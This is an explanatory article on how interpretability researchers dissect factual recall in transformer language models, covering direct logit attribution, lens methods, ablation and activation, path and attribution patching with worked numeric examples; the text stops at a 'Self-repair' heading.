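# Factual recall and attention in transformers: the methods of dissection and their limits

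## The parts of a transformer and the task of recalling a fact

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of AI research that tries to explain what a neural network does by taking apart the computation inside it. For several years its main subject has been the transformer, the type of network behind ChatGPT, Claude and most other large language models. A transformer contains billions of numbers, called weights or parameters, which training sets through small automatic adjustments. Nobody designs these numbers or knows beforehand what they will do. *A Mathematical Framework for Transformer Circuits* (Elhage, Nanda and colleagues, 2021) compares the researcher's task to turning a compiled program back into readable source code.

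Researchers who dissect transformers often study factual recall. Given the words "Michael Jordan plays the sport of", a reasonably capable model continues with "basketball". The prompt does not contain that word, so the connection between Jordan and the sport has to come from the weights. The answer is also short and easy to score, and there are thousands of similar prompts.

### From prompt to prediction

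A program called a tokenizer first cuts the text into tokens, which are words or pieces of words from a fixed vocabulary. The example becomes six tokens: "Michael", "Jordan", "plays", "the", "sport", "of". The model then looks up each token's vector, a list of numbers, in a table called the embedding matrix. In GPT-2 XL, a 1.5-billion-parameter model from 2019 that researchers used for much of the early work on facts, each vector has 1,600 numbers. GPT-2 also adds a vector for the token's position. Newer models usually encode position inside the attention computation instead (Zhang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026, *Locate, Steer, and Improve*).

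The six vectors then pass through a stack of layers, 48 of them in GPT-2 XL. Each layer has an attention part, made up of several attention heads that copy information from earlier token positions to the current one, and an MLP layer (for "multi-layer perceptron"), which processes one position at a time. Neither part replaces the vector. Each computes a new vector and adds it to the old one. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, write the step for one position as

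state after the layer = state before it + attention output + MLP output.

After the last layer, the model takes the vector at the final token, "of", rescales it, and multiplies it by another matrix, the unembedding. This gives every token in the vocabulary a score, called a logit. The softmax function turns the logits into probabilities. The probability of token t is exp(z(t)) divided by the sum of exp(z(u)) over all tokens u, where z is the logit. Only differences between logits affect the probabilities. If the logit for "basketball" is 3 higher than the logit for "baseball", "basketball" is about 20 times as probable (exp(3) ≈ 20), and adding 10 to every logit would change neither probability. Researchers who want to know why the model prefers "basketball" therefore often study the difference between two logits rather than a single logit.

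Information in these models flows only from left to right, so the vector at "Michael" cannot depend on "Jordan", which comes later. The vector at "Jordan" can depend on both tokens, so it is the first that could distinguish this Michael from any other. The last token of a name comes up repeatedly in experiments on facts.

### The residual stream as a running sum

Elhage and colleagues call the vector at each position the residual stream. Each layer only adds to it, so the stream at any depth is the original embedding plus the outputs of all earlier layers. The stream does no processing itself, but layers communicate through it. Each layer multiplies the stream by a matrix to get its input ("reading") and adds its output back to the stream ("writing").

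The same holds for single heads. The standard description of attention joins the results of all the heads in a layer into one long vector and multiplies that by one output matrix. But one can cut the matrix into blocks, one for each head, and the arithmetic comes out the same as if every head had added its own output separately. So the whole history of the final token unrolls into

final state = embedding + sum of all head outputs + sum of all MLP outputs,

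where each output is the one computed at that position. GPT-2 XL has 25 heads in each of its 48 layers, so the sum has one embedding term, 1,200 head terms and 48 MLP terms, besides some constant vectors (biases) that are the same for every prompt.

Anyone who records those vectors during a run and adds them up gets the final state, to within rounding error. This convenient property is rare in neural networks, and most methods for dissecting transformers start from it.

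Normalisation makes it a little harder to separate the components' contributions. Before each layer, and again before the unembedding, the model subtracts the average of the vector's numbers, divides by their spread, then applies a learned scaling and shift. Elhage and colleagues show that everything except the division is a fixed operation that one can fold into the neighbouring matrices. The divisor depends on the whole vector. Suppose, for simplicity, that the vector has only two numbers, that one component contributed (3, 0) and another (0, 4), and that normalising means dividing by the vector's length. The sum (3, 4) has length 5, so the second component's contribution after normalisation is 0.8. Without the first component, the length falls to 4 and the second component's contribution rises to 1, although its own output has not changed.

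If we hold the normalisation divisor at its value from a single run, the logits also split exactly. Ameisen, Lindsey and colleagues (2025) do this in *Circuit Tracing* to make the effects they measure linear. Zhang and colleagues leave normalisation out of their equations and remark that high-level analyses often ignore it. This is reasonable for an outline, but riskier when asking what would have happened without some component, because the divisor would have been different.

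A more serious limit is that the terms depend on one another. A head in layer 30 computes its output from states that already contain the outputs of the 29 layers before it, so the sum shows what each component added but not why. For example, a late head at "of" may add a vector that strongly favours "basketball" only because it carried over something that MLP layers had put into the stream at "Jordan". The sum for "of" does not include those MLP outputs, because they belong to another position. Terms can also cancel, and Elhage and colleagues found hints that some heads and neurons write the negative of what they read, which clears space in the stream for later use.

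### What a head does and what a neuron does

An attention head assigns a weight to the current position and to each earlier one. These weights, called the head's attention pattern, are nonnegative and sum to one. The head uses them to take a weighted average of the states at those positions, multiplies the average by a fixed matrix, and adds the result to the state at the current position. A head at "of" with nearly all its weight on "Jordan" therefore copies some part of the state at "Jordan" to the end of the prompt. One set of parameters, the OV circuit, determines which part the head copies, and another, the QK circuit, determines the attention pattern.

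An MLP layer consists of neurons, 6,400 per layer in GPT-2 XL. Each neuron has a vector of input weights, k, and a vector of output weights, v. It multiplies k with the state x, number by number, and adds up the products to get k·x. It then passes that total through a function σ that leaves large positive values roughly unchanged and flattens negative ones to about zero. The result, s = σ(k·x), is the neuron's activation, and the neuron adds s times v to the stream. In effect, it adds v to the extent that the state points along k. Many newer models multiply in a second, gating term, which changes how the activation is computed, but the neuron still adds a multiple of v. Because this resembles looking something up under a key, researchers have described MLP layers as memories. Elhage and colleagues estimated that these layers hold two thirds of a standard transformer's parameters, and acknowledged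 in 2021 that they had had little success in understanding them.

In *Deep Learning Models Also Recall Features*, Beckmann (2026) uses the basketball example to show how these parts work together. One head copies "Michael" to the position of "Jordan". A neuron in an MLP layer there responds to the two names together, and its output weights add "plays basketball" and "Chicago Bulls player" to the stream. Another head carries this information to the last position, where it raises the logit of "basketball". Beckmann presents this account as an idealisation. It leaves out normalisation and assigns one neuron to each concept, which is mostly false of real models.

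### Neurons with several meanings, and features

Many neurons respond to unrelated things. *Interpreting Neural Networks through the Polytope Lens* (2022) uses the word "polysemantic" only for these neurons, so a neuron that responds to lions and legal citations would count, but one that responds to lions and house cats would not. A polysemantic neuron can't be read as a simple if-then rule, because its activation doesn't indicate which of the things it responds to is present.

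The leading explanation is superposition, the hypothesis that a model represents more concepts than it has neurons (or, for the residual stream, more than the vector has dimensions) by spreading each concept over many of them. A plane has only two directions at right angles to each other, but it can hold three arrows 120 degrees apart, each standing for a concept. If only the first concept is active, with strength 1, a measurement along either of the other arrows gives −0.5, which a cut-off at zero removes. If two are active together at that strength, each measures only 0.5, half of what it should. Three concepts therefore fit into two dimensions with tolerable error, provided they seldom occur together. High-dimensional spaces have room for a great many directions that are nearly at right angles, and facts about particular people seem ideal for this kind of packing, since very few people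 come up at any one word.

*Toy Models of Superposition* (2022) showed that small artificial networks do this, and that both clean and polysemantic neurons can result. The evidence from full-sized models is less direct. They also contain both kinds of neuron, and neurons in the first MLP layer of language models are often extremely polysemantic, as the toy model would predict. The paper predicts that superposition will carry over to real networks, but expresses much less confidence that the tidy geometric arrangements it found will too. A polysemantic neuron does not prove superposition, because a network with exactly as many concepts as neurons could still have polysemantic neurons if the directions for its concepts were not aligned with individual neurons.

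If concepts lie along directions and not in single neurons, we can look for the directions with a sparse autoencoder, a small second network. It takes a state x from the model, computes a much longer list of activations a from it, and rebuilds x as a weighted sum of learned directions, with the entries of a as the weights. Training minimises the reconstruction error plus a penalty on the size of the activations, so that only a few are above zero at any time. Each unit of this learned dictionary is called a feature. A related network, the transcoder, imitates what an MLP layer computes instead of rebuilding one state. Ameisen and colleagues report that in many cases features match concepts people can name, but they call the methods imperfect.

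The word "feature" has two senses. Rai, Zhou and colleagues (2024), in *A Practical Review of Mechanistic Interpretability for Transformer-Based Language Models*, define a feature as an understandable property of the input that the model's activations encode. The word can also mean whatever unit a trained dictionary produces, which may not match a property the model encodes. Hu, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference*, stress that a dictionary is only one possible decomposition of a model's activity. They cite evidence that separately trained dictionaries can differ in their individual features even when the larger subspaces those features occupy are similar. It is therefore safer to use "feature" for the dictionary's unit and leave open how well that unit fits the model.

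### Facts as test items

To study recall for more than one athlete, researchers write facts in the same three-part form: a subject (Michael Jordan), a relation (plays the sport of) and an attribute (basketball). Many papers, including Meng and colleagues', say "object" instead of "attribute". The prompt supplies the subject and the relation, and the model has to supply the attribute.

Meng and colleagues built a dataset of this kind, CounterFact, which many later experiments have used. It has 21,919 records covering 20,391 subjects and 749 attributes. The prompts come from templates such as "___ plays the sport of", where the blank is filled with a name such as LeBron James. The dataset was built to test whether a model could be made to output something false, so each record pairs the true attribute with a false one for the same relation. Each record also includes paraphrases of the prompt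 and ten "neighbourhood" prompts about other subjects that share the true attribute. *Does Localization Inform Editing?* (2023) gives the example "Paris is located in France", with "is situated in" as a paraphrase and Marseille as a neighbour. An edit that makes the model place Paris in another country should also change its answer to the paraphrase, but not its answer about Marseille.

The dataset is now used beyond its first purpose. *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in Mamba* (2024) used its first 2,000 records to compare edits in a Pythia transformer with edits in Mamba, a model with a different architecture. Each CounterFact record contains a fact about the world, which a given model may not have learned. Before any editing, GPT-2 XL gave the false attribute a higher probability than the true one in 22.2% of Meng and colleagues' test cases. Experiments on recall have to drop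 such cases first, or they will measure guessing instead. When Meng and colleagues extended their tracing experiments to larger models, they removed the prompts that those models would have completed differently.

Selection does not remove every guess. A Google DeepMind team studied 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players in Pythia 2.8B, keeping only athletes for whom the model gave the correct sport a probability above 50%. The team chose that threshold to limit lucky guesses, but noted that with three sports to choose from, some would still pass.

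### What a mechanistic explanation promises

The DeepMind team trained a probe, a simple classifier, to predict the same athletes' sports from the residual stream at the last token of each name. By layer 6 it was accurate on athletes it had not seen in training. This correlation shows that the sport can be recovered from the state at that point, but it doesn't establish a mechanism in which the model uses that information. Hu and colleagues point to experiments in which models encoded linguistic properties that their task did not require.

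The team also built a classifier from the model's weights, without any training. They found a head in layer 16 that copies from the name to the end of the prompt, and multiplied the head's copying matrix by the unembedding vectors for the three sports. When this classifier replaced everything the model does from layer 16 onwards at the name's last token, accuracy fell only from 100% to 98%. The second result is much more informative than the first, because it identifies a part of the model and describes how that part turns a state into logits.

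Others draw the boundary of the field differently. Rai and colleagues count any work that describes a model's internals as mechanistic interpretability, which would include the trained probe. *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) requires a chain from cause to effect with no unexplained gaps. Its companion paper, *Evaluating Explanations* (2025), also requires an explanation to refer to real entities within the model and to yield testable predictions. This high standard assumes that networks have a description people can understand, built up from simpler modular parts. *There Will Be a Scientific Theory of Deep Learning* (2026) describes the field as guided by that belief, though nothing about training guarantees that it is true.

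Hu and colleagues divide the work of reaching such an explanation into successive steps: finding that information is present, showing that the model uses it, showing that a component matters, learning what that component does, and finding out how the components depend on one another. Researchers test the later steps by predicting the effect of an intervention. If Beckmann's account of the Michael Jordan example is right, replacing the state at "Jordan" with the state at "Ruth" from a run on "Babe Ruth plays the sport of" should change the answer to "baseball", provided the replacement comes after the MLP layers have added the sport and before a head has carried it to "of". The same replacement in the last layer should do nothing, because no head remains to carry the sport to "of". A probe's accuracy, however high, would not have predicted either result.

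## Direct contribution: what each part adds to the answer

The unrolled sum for the final token also splits the answer's score into parts. Let x be the state at "of" after the last layer, and let c₁, c₂, …, cₙ be the vectors in that sum, such as the output of a single head. Let s be the normalisation divisor, and let u(t) be the output direction of token t, which is its vector in the unembedding once the fixed steps of normalisation are folded in. The logit is

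z(t) = x·u(t)/s + b(t),

where b(t) is the same for every prompt. Replacing x with its parts gives

z(t) = c₁·u(t)/s + c₂·u(t)/s + … + cₙ·u(t)/s + b(t).

The term c·u(t)/s is the component's direct contribution to token t, and researchers call the method direct logit attribution. To study why a model prefers "basketball" to "football", they use the difference between the two output directions:

direct contribution to the difference = c·(u(basketball) − u(football))/s.

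Using the s from the actual run in every term freezes the normalisation, so the terms add up exactly to the model's logits. *Characterizing Mechanisms for Factual Recall in Language Models* (Yu, Merullo and Pavlick, 2023) leaves s out. This does not change the ranking of heads on a single prompt, because they all share the same s, but the terms no longer add up to the logits, and their sizes are hard to compare between prompts.

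### A worked example

Suppose a model has five components, its vectors have two numbers each, and b(t) is zero. The output direction is (7, 1) for "basketball" and (1, 4) for "football", so the difference is (6, −3). The components' invented outputs add up to (8, 6). If normalising means dividing this sum by its length, then s = 10.

| Component, in order | Output at "of" | To "basketball" | To "football" | To the difference |
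|---|---|---|---|---|
| Embedding | (0, 1) | 0.1 | 0.4 | −0.3 |
| Early MLP layer | (1, 2) | 0.9 | 0.9 | 0.0 |
| Head A | (6, 1) | 4.3 | 1.0 | 3.3 |
| Head B | (−1, 1) | −0.6 | 0.3 | −0.9 |
| Late MLP layer | (2, 1) | 1.5 | 0.6 | 0.9 |
| Sum | (8, 6) | 6.2 | 3.2 | 3.0 |

Head A contributes more than the whole difference, so a percentage share makes little sense. The early MLP layer raises the scores of both sports equally, so it adds nothing to the difference. If the comparison were with "Chicago" instead of "football", the layer's contribution might be large.

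Freezing s ignores how removing a part changes the normalisation, as the table also shows. With s frozen, subtracting head A's 3.3 predicts a difference of −0.3. But without head A the sum is (2, 5), whose length is about 5.4, so proper normalisation would give a difference of about −0.6, though "Football" scores higher either way. Even the second figure assumes that head B and the late MLP layer would have produced the same outputs without head A.

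Yu and colleagues used contributions of this kind to look for important heads in Pythia-1.4b. Their prompts stated a falsehood, such as "The capital of Poland is London", and then asked for the capital. For each of the model's 384 heads, they computed the contribution to the difference between the memorised answer, "Warsaw", and the one in the prompt, "London". They shortlisted heads that consistently favoured one answer, then multiplied each head's contribution by various factors and kept the heads with the strongest effect. When they applied a factor of −0.7 to a single head in layer 15, the model gave the city in the prompt 88% of the time and the memorised capital 4% of the time. They found this head through its direct contributions, but showed its importance by scaling it. A negative factor also reverses a head's output, so we cannot infer from the 88% what would happen if the head were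 absent.

### Lenses: decoding the stream early

We can also stop adding partway through the model. The logit lens, introduced in the 2020 blog post *interpreting GPT*, applies the final normalisation and the unembedding to the residual stream at a middle layer, then ranks the tokens as if the model had ended there. In the worked example, the state just after head A is (7, 4), and the lens gives "basketball" a lead of about 3.7. The direct contributions of the same three components add up to only 3.0, because they are divided by the length of the final state, while the lens divides by the length of the state just after head A.

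*Interpreting Key Mechanisms of Factual Recall in Transformer-Based Language Models* (Lv, Chen and Zhang, 2024) applied this decoding to GPT-2 small, a 12-layer model, with prompts such as "As we all know, the capital of France is". The country's name became noticeable at layer 9, and the capital overtook it at layer 10, so the country's name looks like an intermediate step toward the answer.

The logit lens relies on a direction meaning the same thing in a middle layer as at the end. In *Eliciting Latent Predictions from Transformers with the Tuned Lens*, Belrose, Ostrovsky and colleagues (2023) found that the logit lens is often brittle. Their tuned lens corrects for representations that rotate, shift or stretch from layer to layer. For each layer, they train a matrix A and a vector b so that decoding Ah + b as usual, where h is the layer's state, gives probabilities as close as possible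 to the model's final ones. On models of up to 20 billion parameters, the tuned lens predicted the output more reliably than the logit lens.

But a lens trained to match the model's output tends to predict the answer before the model has computed it. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues, 2026) compared lenses on Claude Sonnet 4.5, using a question that required the model to identify Mars and then give its colour. The tuned lens ranked "red" first from 38% of the way through the model and displaced "Mars". In roughly the first third of the model, nearly all the tuned lens's advantage over the logit lens came from b, a term that is the same for every input.

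Gurnee and colleagues' own method, the Jacobian lens or J-lens, asks what a state tends to cause. A Jacobian is a matrix of slopes. Each entry gives the rate at which one number in the final state changes when one number in the middle state changes slightly. They compute these slopes on 1,000 prompts, for the effect of each position on itself and on all later positions, and average them into one matrix J per layer. The readout is

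lens(h) = softmax(W·norm(Jh)),

where W is the unembedding. If J is the identity matrix, which leaves every vector unchanged, this is the logit lens. Including later positions should help with facts, since the state at "Jordan" affects the score of "basketball" four tokens further on.

On the Mars question, the J-lens showed "color", then "Mars", then "red", while the logit lens showed only fragments in the first 58% of the model. Across six kinds of prompt with a known unspoken step, the J-lens found that step more reliably than the other two lenses, though it was only modestly better than the logit lens on two-step factual questions. On those questions, removing the J-lens direction for the unspoken step changed the output about twice as much as removing the other lenses' directions. The J-lens was the worst of the three at predicting the next token, which Gurnee and colleagues accept because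 they did not design it for that.

These gains may not extend to small, old models. *J-Lens a failed replication on GPT-2* found that the J-lens did worse than the logit lens at all 11 layers examined in GPT-2 small, and fitting it on 150 text sequences instead of 30 made almost no difference. A poor result is unsurprising on one of the tests, which measured how highly each lens ranked the correct answer, but the J-lens also did worse on a task that should have favoured it.

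Because the J-lens averages over contexts, its readout describes a general tendency, whereas a direct contribution is specific to one run. If a direction raises a token's score by 1 in half of all contexts and lowers it by 1 in the other half, its average effect is zero, even though it affects the score in every context. Ostrow, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *A Mathematical Theory of the Jacobian Lens*, show that the J-lens favours directions whose effects grow through the layers, persist across token positions and stay consistent between contexts.

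The R-lens, described in *R-lens making J-lens more faithful on early layers*, is a later version of the J-lens that tries to improve the slopes. It treats the normalisation divisor as constant while computing them, much as direct logit attribution does, and simplifies the slopes of the MLP layers. On "The athlete Michael Jordan plays the sport of", it showed "basketball" at the "Jordan" token by layer 4, compared with layer 20 for the J-lens. The advantage depends on the task, since *U-Space* (2026) found no early-layer improvement from the R-lens in its experiments on a model's uncertainty.

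The J++ lens (Ayonrinde and Lindsey 2026, in *Circuits Updates*) builds on the R-lens and addresses token positions where the slopes are very noisy. It sorts the states at each layer into clusters, fits a Jacobian to each cluster, and combines the Jacobians using learned weights, which mostly discard the clusters that give poor readouts. It also filters out spurious tokens. The result is still one matrix per layer. Ayonrinde and Lindsey report that it shows intermediate steps more reliably than the J-lens or the R-lens, but they present the work as preliminary.

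### When the contribution is close to zero

An early MLP layer's output at "Jordan" is not part of the sum at "of", so its direct contribution is zero, however much the answer depends on it. Suppose head A's output in the worked example is copied entirely from such a layer's output at "Jordan". Removing that layer would then remove head A's contribution of 3.3, and the model would answer "football".

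The early MLP layer at "of" could matter just as much, despite its 0.0 in the table. Its output might mark the prompt as a question about sport, and head A might need that mark to attend to "Jordan". The table would then attribute the contribution entirely to the head, even though the head depended on the MLP layer to find the right token.

The R-lens experiments offer some evidence that early states matter in ways that direct decoding misses. On 30 two-step questions, the researchers removed the direction for the unstated middle term from the states in the first half of the layers, at one position near the end of the prompt. In all but two of the smaller models, removing the R-lens direction lowered accuracy much more than removing the logit lens direction. Those models were using early information that lay largely outside the direction the unembedding picks out.

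### When only later layers can read the output

A component may also write something that later layers have to convert into an answer. Lv and colleagues found two heads in GPT-2 small that carry the country's name to the end of the prompt. The more attention these heads paid to the country, the more strongly their outputs pointed along that country's output direction (correlations of 0.77 and 0.90). A later MLP layer then pushed the state towards the capital. If we measure only contributions to "Paris", we miss how writing "France" helps the MLP layer produce it. However, one of the two heads can also map some countries to their capitals by itself.

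In that example the intermediate step at least corresponds to a token, but other outputs may decode to nonsense. When Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 the sequence of a fluorescent protein, or a face drawn in text characters, the logit lens showed mostly noise, while the J-lens showed a coherent series of concepts. The J-lens also misses some information. It has one direction per token, so "photosynthesis" appears only as "phot". And the model can use a line's character count to decide where to break it without that count passing through the representations the J-lens picks out.

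The problem may be smaller for single neurons. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model. However, they interpreted the outputs with the J-lens, so the result does not show that direct decoding would have given the right meanings. For dictionary features, *Query Lens* (Lee, Bang and colleagues, 2026) adds a feature's effects through later modules to its direct effect on the output.

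### When a head lowers the right answer

Head B has a direct contribution of −0.9 because it lowers "basketball" by 0.6 and raises "football" by 0.3. A head could also contribute −0.9 by leaving "basketball" unchanged and raising "football" by 0.9, which would suggest a very different role. Yu and colleagues found heads that favour the city in the prompt over the memorised capital. On their misleading prompts, such a head pushes the model away from the true answer, but copying from the text is often what a model should do.

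Even a head that really suppresses the right answer may improve the model overall. Lv and colleagues found that the final layer suppressed correct predictions in every model they studied, from GPT-2 small to the 7-billion-parameter Llama 2. Its attention heads added common tokens, and its MLP pushed the state towards an average token. They interpret this as protection against overconfidence.

The training objective makes this plausible. Training penalises a model by −ln p, where p is the probability it gave to the token that came next. Suppose there are only two possible answers. Raising the favourite from 90% to 99% reduces the penalty by about 0.10 when the favourite is right, but increases it by about 2.30 when it is wrong. The extra confidence lowers the average penalty only if the favourite is wrong less than about 4% of the time. A head that holds back the favourite can lower the score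 on a set of well-known facts, where the favourite is nearly always right, and still be useful on ordinary text.

### What the number establishes

Head A's contribution of 3.3 is exactly how much the lead of "basketball" would shrink if we subtracted the head's output from the final state and kept s and every other component's output unchanged. The figure applies to one prompt, one position and one pair of answers. It doesn't show where the head got its information or whether it would do the same for another athlete. It also doesn't measure the effect of removing the head during the run, because later components would then receive a different input and might respond differently. To measure that effect, researchers have to change a state partway through and let the rest of the model run, as in activation patching.

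## Causal effect: replacing a state and watching the output

The simplest intervention is ablation. The researcher runs the model, replaces one component's output, and lets all later components compute from the altered residual stream. The replacement can be a vector of zeros (zero ablation), the component's average output over many prompts (mean ablation), or its output on another prompt (resample ablation).

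Suppose we zero-ablate head A in the worked example, holding the divisor s at 10. Its 3.3 disappears from the lead of "basketball" over "football", but later components may react too. Say that head B, which had lowered the lead by 0.9, now adds nothing, and that the late MLP layer's contribution rises from 0.9 to 2.1. The lead then falls only from 3.0 to 1.8. McGrath, Rahtz and colleagues (2023), in *The Hydra Effect*, use three terms from causal inference to keep such numbers apart:

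- The total effect is the change when we replace the component's output and let everything after it respond, here −1.2.
- The direct effect is the change when we replace the output but hold all other components at their original outputs, here −3.3.
- The indirect effect is the change when the component keeps its own output but the later ones take the outputs they would have after the ablation, here +2.1.

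The direct effect of a zero ablation is the negative of the direct contribution. The total effect equals the sum of the direct and indirect effects only because we fixed s. An MLP layer at "Jordan" has only an indirect effect on the answer at "of".

### Activation patching

An ablation removes everything a component wrote, which may include several kinds of information. Activation patching is more selective, because the replacement comes from a run on a second prompt that differs from the first in one chosen respect. With the Jordan example, the procedure is:

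1. Run the model on "Michael Jordan plays the sport of" (the clean prompt) and save its internal states.
2. Run it on "Babe Ruth plays the sport of" (the corrupted prompt) and record the lead of "basketball" over "baseball".
3. Run the corrupted prompt again, overwrite one state with the saved one, and record the new lead.
4. Repeat for every component and position of interest.

The two prompts need the same number of tokens, so that the positions match. Researchers often rescale the result:

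patching effect = (patched lead − corrupted lead) / (clean lead − corrupted lead).

If the lead is 3 on the clean prompt, −5 on the corrupted one and 1 after patching, the effect is 6/8, or 0.75.

The second prompt determines what the experiment can find. *How to use and interpret activation patching* (Heimersheim and Nanda, 2024) gives the example of "The Colosseum is in". Patching from "The Louvre is in" finds the parts of the model that handle the landmark, while patching from an Italian version finds the parts that track the language. A component that only recognises a question about sport would produce the same output for Michael Jordan and Babe Ruth, so swapping its outputs would change nothing, even if the answer depended heavily on it.

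### Breaking an answer or restoring it

The steps above use denoising, which puts clean states into a corrupted run to see what restores the answer. Noising puts corrupted states into a clean run to see what breaks the answer. The two methods can give opposite results. Suppose two heads, A and B, both carry information about Jordan, and a later component uses their output to produce the answer.

| How the answer depends on A and B | Break A alone in the clean run | Restore A alone in the corrupted run |
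|---|---|---|
| Either is enough | Answer survives | Answer returns |
| Both are necessary | Answer disappears | Answer stays wrong |

Breaking heads one at a time makes two heads look unimportant if either is enough on its own, and restoring them one at a time does the same if both are necessary. *Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) adds a case in which the contributions add up, and proves that both breaking and restoring find it.

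Restoring a late component also restores the effects of earlier components that fed into it. Heimersheim and Nanda imagine a model that completes "Nobel Peace" with "Prize". A head copies "Nobel" to the position of "Peace", and a neuron there responds to the combination. Restoring the neuron's output alone brings back "Prize", because the saved output already reflects both words. Restoring the head alone does nothing, since "Peace" is still missing. Breaking any of these parts stops the model from producing "Prize". So if restoring a state is enough to recover the answer, the computation may have happened anywhere before that state.

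### Following one route

Patching a component changes the input of everything downstream, so the result doesn't show whether head A acts on the answer through head B, or acts on it directly while B merely adjusts the result. Path patching changes only what one component receives from another. *Interpretability in the Wild* (2022) does this in two stages. To measure the route from one head to another, the researchers patch the sending head while freezing all other heads at their original outputs, and save what the receiving head would have computed. They then rerun the original prompt and patch only the receiving head with that saved value.

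Goldowsky-Dill, MacLeod and colleagues (2023), in *Localizing Model Behavior with Path Patching*, extend the method to any set of routes by giving each route its own copy of the input. Take a toy model with two layers, f and g, in which every state is a single number:

output = x + f(x) + g(x + f(x)), with f(x) = 2x and g(y) = y².

For x = 1 the output is 1 + 2 + 9 = 12. If we give f the input 0 instead, the output falls to 1 + 0 + 1 = 2, a total effect of −10. If only g receives the altered f, the output is 1 + 2 + 1 = 4, so the route through g accounts for −8. The direct route from f to the output accounts for the other −2.

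The same technique can test a whole explanation. Researchers feed a different prompt into every route that the explanation treats as irrelevant and measure how much the output changes. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues tested a simple account of how two heads in a small attention-only model continue a phrase that has appeared before. The account explained 28.2% of the heads' effect on the model's loss, its prediction error. Adding routes to the account raised this to 73.5%, partly because one of the heads also favoured certain repeated words regardless of what came before them.

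Attention knockout is a cruder method that stops one position from attending to another in chosen layers, by setting the attention score between them to minus infinity before the softmax. If the model stops giving the right answer when "of" can't attend to "Jordan" in some layers, information probably passed directly from "Jordan" to "of" in those layers. But the remaining weights must still sum to one, so the knockout also amplifies whatever the head reads from other positions. If a head had given weights of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1 to three positions, removing the 0.6 raises the others to 0.75 and 0.25. Information can also still travel from "Jordan" to "of" through a position in between.

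### How the set-up changes the finding

Researchers can corrupt a prompt by replacing its subject with a matched one or, as Meng and colleagues did when tracing facts, by adding random noise to the subject's embeddings. Zhang and Nanda (2023), in *Towards Best Practices of Activation Patching in Language Models*, compared the two approaches on GPT-2 XL with 145 pairs of factual prompts. They restored the outputs of five neighbouring MLP layers at a time, at the subject's last token. The effect peaked clearly around layer 16 with noise, but the peak was hardly visible with a matched subject, and across several window sizes it was two to five times lower.

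On some arithmetic tasks in another model, matched prompts gave a sharper peak than noise did, so noise doesn't always exaggerate. But Zhang and Nanda found signs that noise disrupts the mechanism under study. For "When John and Mary went to the office, John gave a book to", the heads in GPT-2 small that copy the answer put an average of 0.58 of their attention on "Mary". With noise on the second "John", they put 0.26 on "Mary" and 0.21 on the first "John". With the matched prompt, which has "Mary" in place of the second "John", they attended to the new correct answer, "John", just as they had to "Mary". Restoring the heads that normally direct their attention recovered the full difference between the names with the matched prompt (1.04 on the rescaled measure), but only about half of it with noise (0.49).

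Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues found that the two corruptions had different effects on the same head. They gave prompts such as "The organization estimates that 40-" to GPT-2 small, which continued them with a number 88.1% of the time. Corrupting the input of one head in layer 5 with noise lowered this to 82.5%, while patching the head from a prompt with a different number left it at 88.0%. They speculate that the head helps recognise that a number is present. The noise removed that information and the other number preserved it, so the head seems to matter for producing a number but not for choosing which one.

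The choice of metric can also change which tokens appear to matter more. In GPT-2 XL, again with noise, Zhang and Nanda compared the effect of restoring MLP outputs at the subject's last token with the effect at its middle tokens. Restoring the last token had 1.74 times the effect of restoring the middle ones when measured by the probability of the right answer, but 0.77 times the effect when measured by the logit difference.

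Changes in probability are hard to compare between runs because they depend strongly on the starting probability. Raising a logit by 2 moves a probability from 0.2% to about 1.5%, but moves one from 27% to about 73%. Measuring probability also hides components that make the right answer less likely. In one of Zhang and Nanda's experiments, corruption had already reduced the probability of the right name to 3%, so no patch could lower it by more than three percentage points, and the metric missed a head that suppresses the name.

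Heimersheim and Nanda usually prefer the logit difference, but it can give false positives. Suppose a patch damages the corrupted run in the Jordan example so badly that the model no longer favours either sport. The lead rises from −5 to 0, so the rescaled effect is 5/8, which looks like a partial recovery. Checking each answer's score separately guards against this error.

Restoring several layers together measures the effect of the whole group, not of its middle layer alone. Zhang and Nanda found that the joint effect at the peak was usually at least 20% larger than the sum of the single-layer effects. The layers may work together, or restoring them together may keep corrupted information out.

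The choice of replacement state affects the result even with matched prompts. Hochman, Shapira and Goldberg (2026), in *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process*, searched for sets of layers that could build up a fact at the subject's position with the other layers bypassed. In Llama 3.1 8B, the alternative sets ended at layer 13.9 on average when the bypassed layers were filled with states from another subject, and at layer 17.7 when they were filled with the most recent state from the set itself. The number of layers needed hardly changed. Hochman and colleagues suspect that conflicting information about another subject forces the model to compute the fact earlier.

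### Attribution patching

Exact patching needs a new run for every component. GPT-2 small has only 144 heads and 12 MLP layers, but about 32,000 connections between components, according to Khadka (2026), in *MechRL*. Attribution patching estimates all the effects together. The researcher runs both prompts once and then uses backpropagation, the calculation that also drives training, to find how steeply the metric m changes with each activation a. The estimate is

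effect ≈ (replacement value of a − current value of a) · (slope of m with respect to a).

Attribution patching assumes that the output's slope stays the same all the way to the replacement value. This assumption fails when a head puts nearly all its attention on one position. Suppose a head divides its attention between two positions, and d is the difference between their scores. The weight on the favoured position is 1/(1 + exp(−d)). At d = 6, the weight is 0.998 and its slope is about 0.0025. If patching changes d to −2, attribution patching predicts that the weight will fall by 8 × 0.0025 = 0.02. It actually falls by 0.88, to 0.12, so the method would rank a large change as negligible.

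*When Attribution Patching Lies* (2026) lists this kind of mismatch among the known failures, along with cancellation, where a component raises the answer by one route and lowers it by another. Small errors in the two estimates can then exceed the net effect. The paper proposes a second-order correction. A plain second-order term, which accounts for how the slope is changing at the starting point, would raise the predicted fall in our example to only 0.10. A variant called integrated gradients averages the slopes at several points between the two inputs, but needs more passes.

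Researchers therefore use attribution patching mainly to shortlist components. Khadka used the integrated-gradients variant to select 3,000 of GPT-2 small's connections for each task, then trained an agent to prune them using exact patching. The agent kept some connections that the task needed and the ranking had undervalued, but it could not recover any outside the shortlist. On prompts such as "The capital of France is", the shortlist scored 0.92 for how closely it reproduced the model's output, where 1 is a perfect match and 0 is the result with every connection cut.

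### Self-repair

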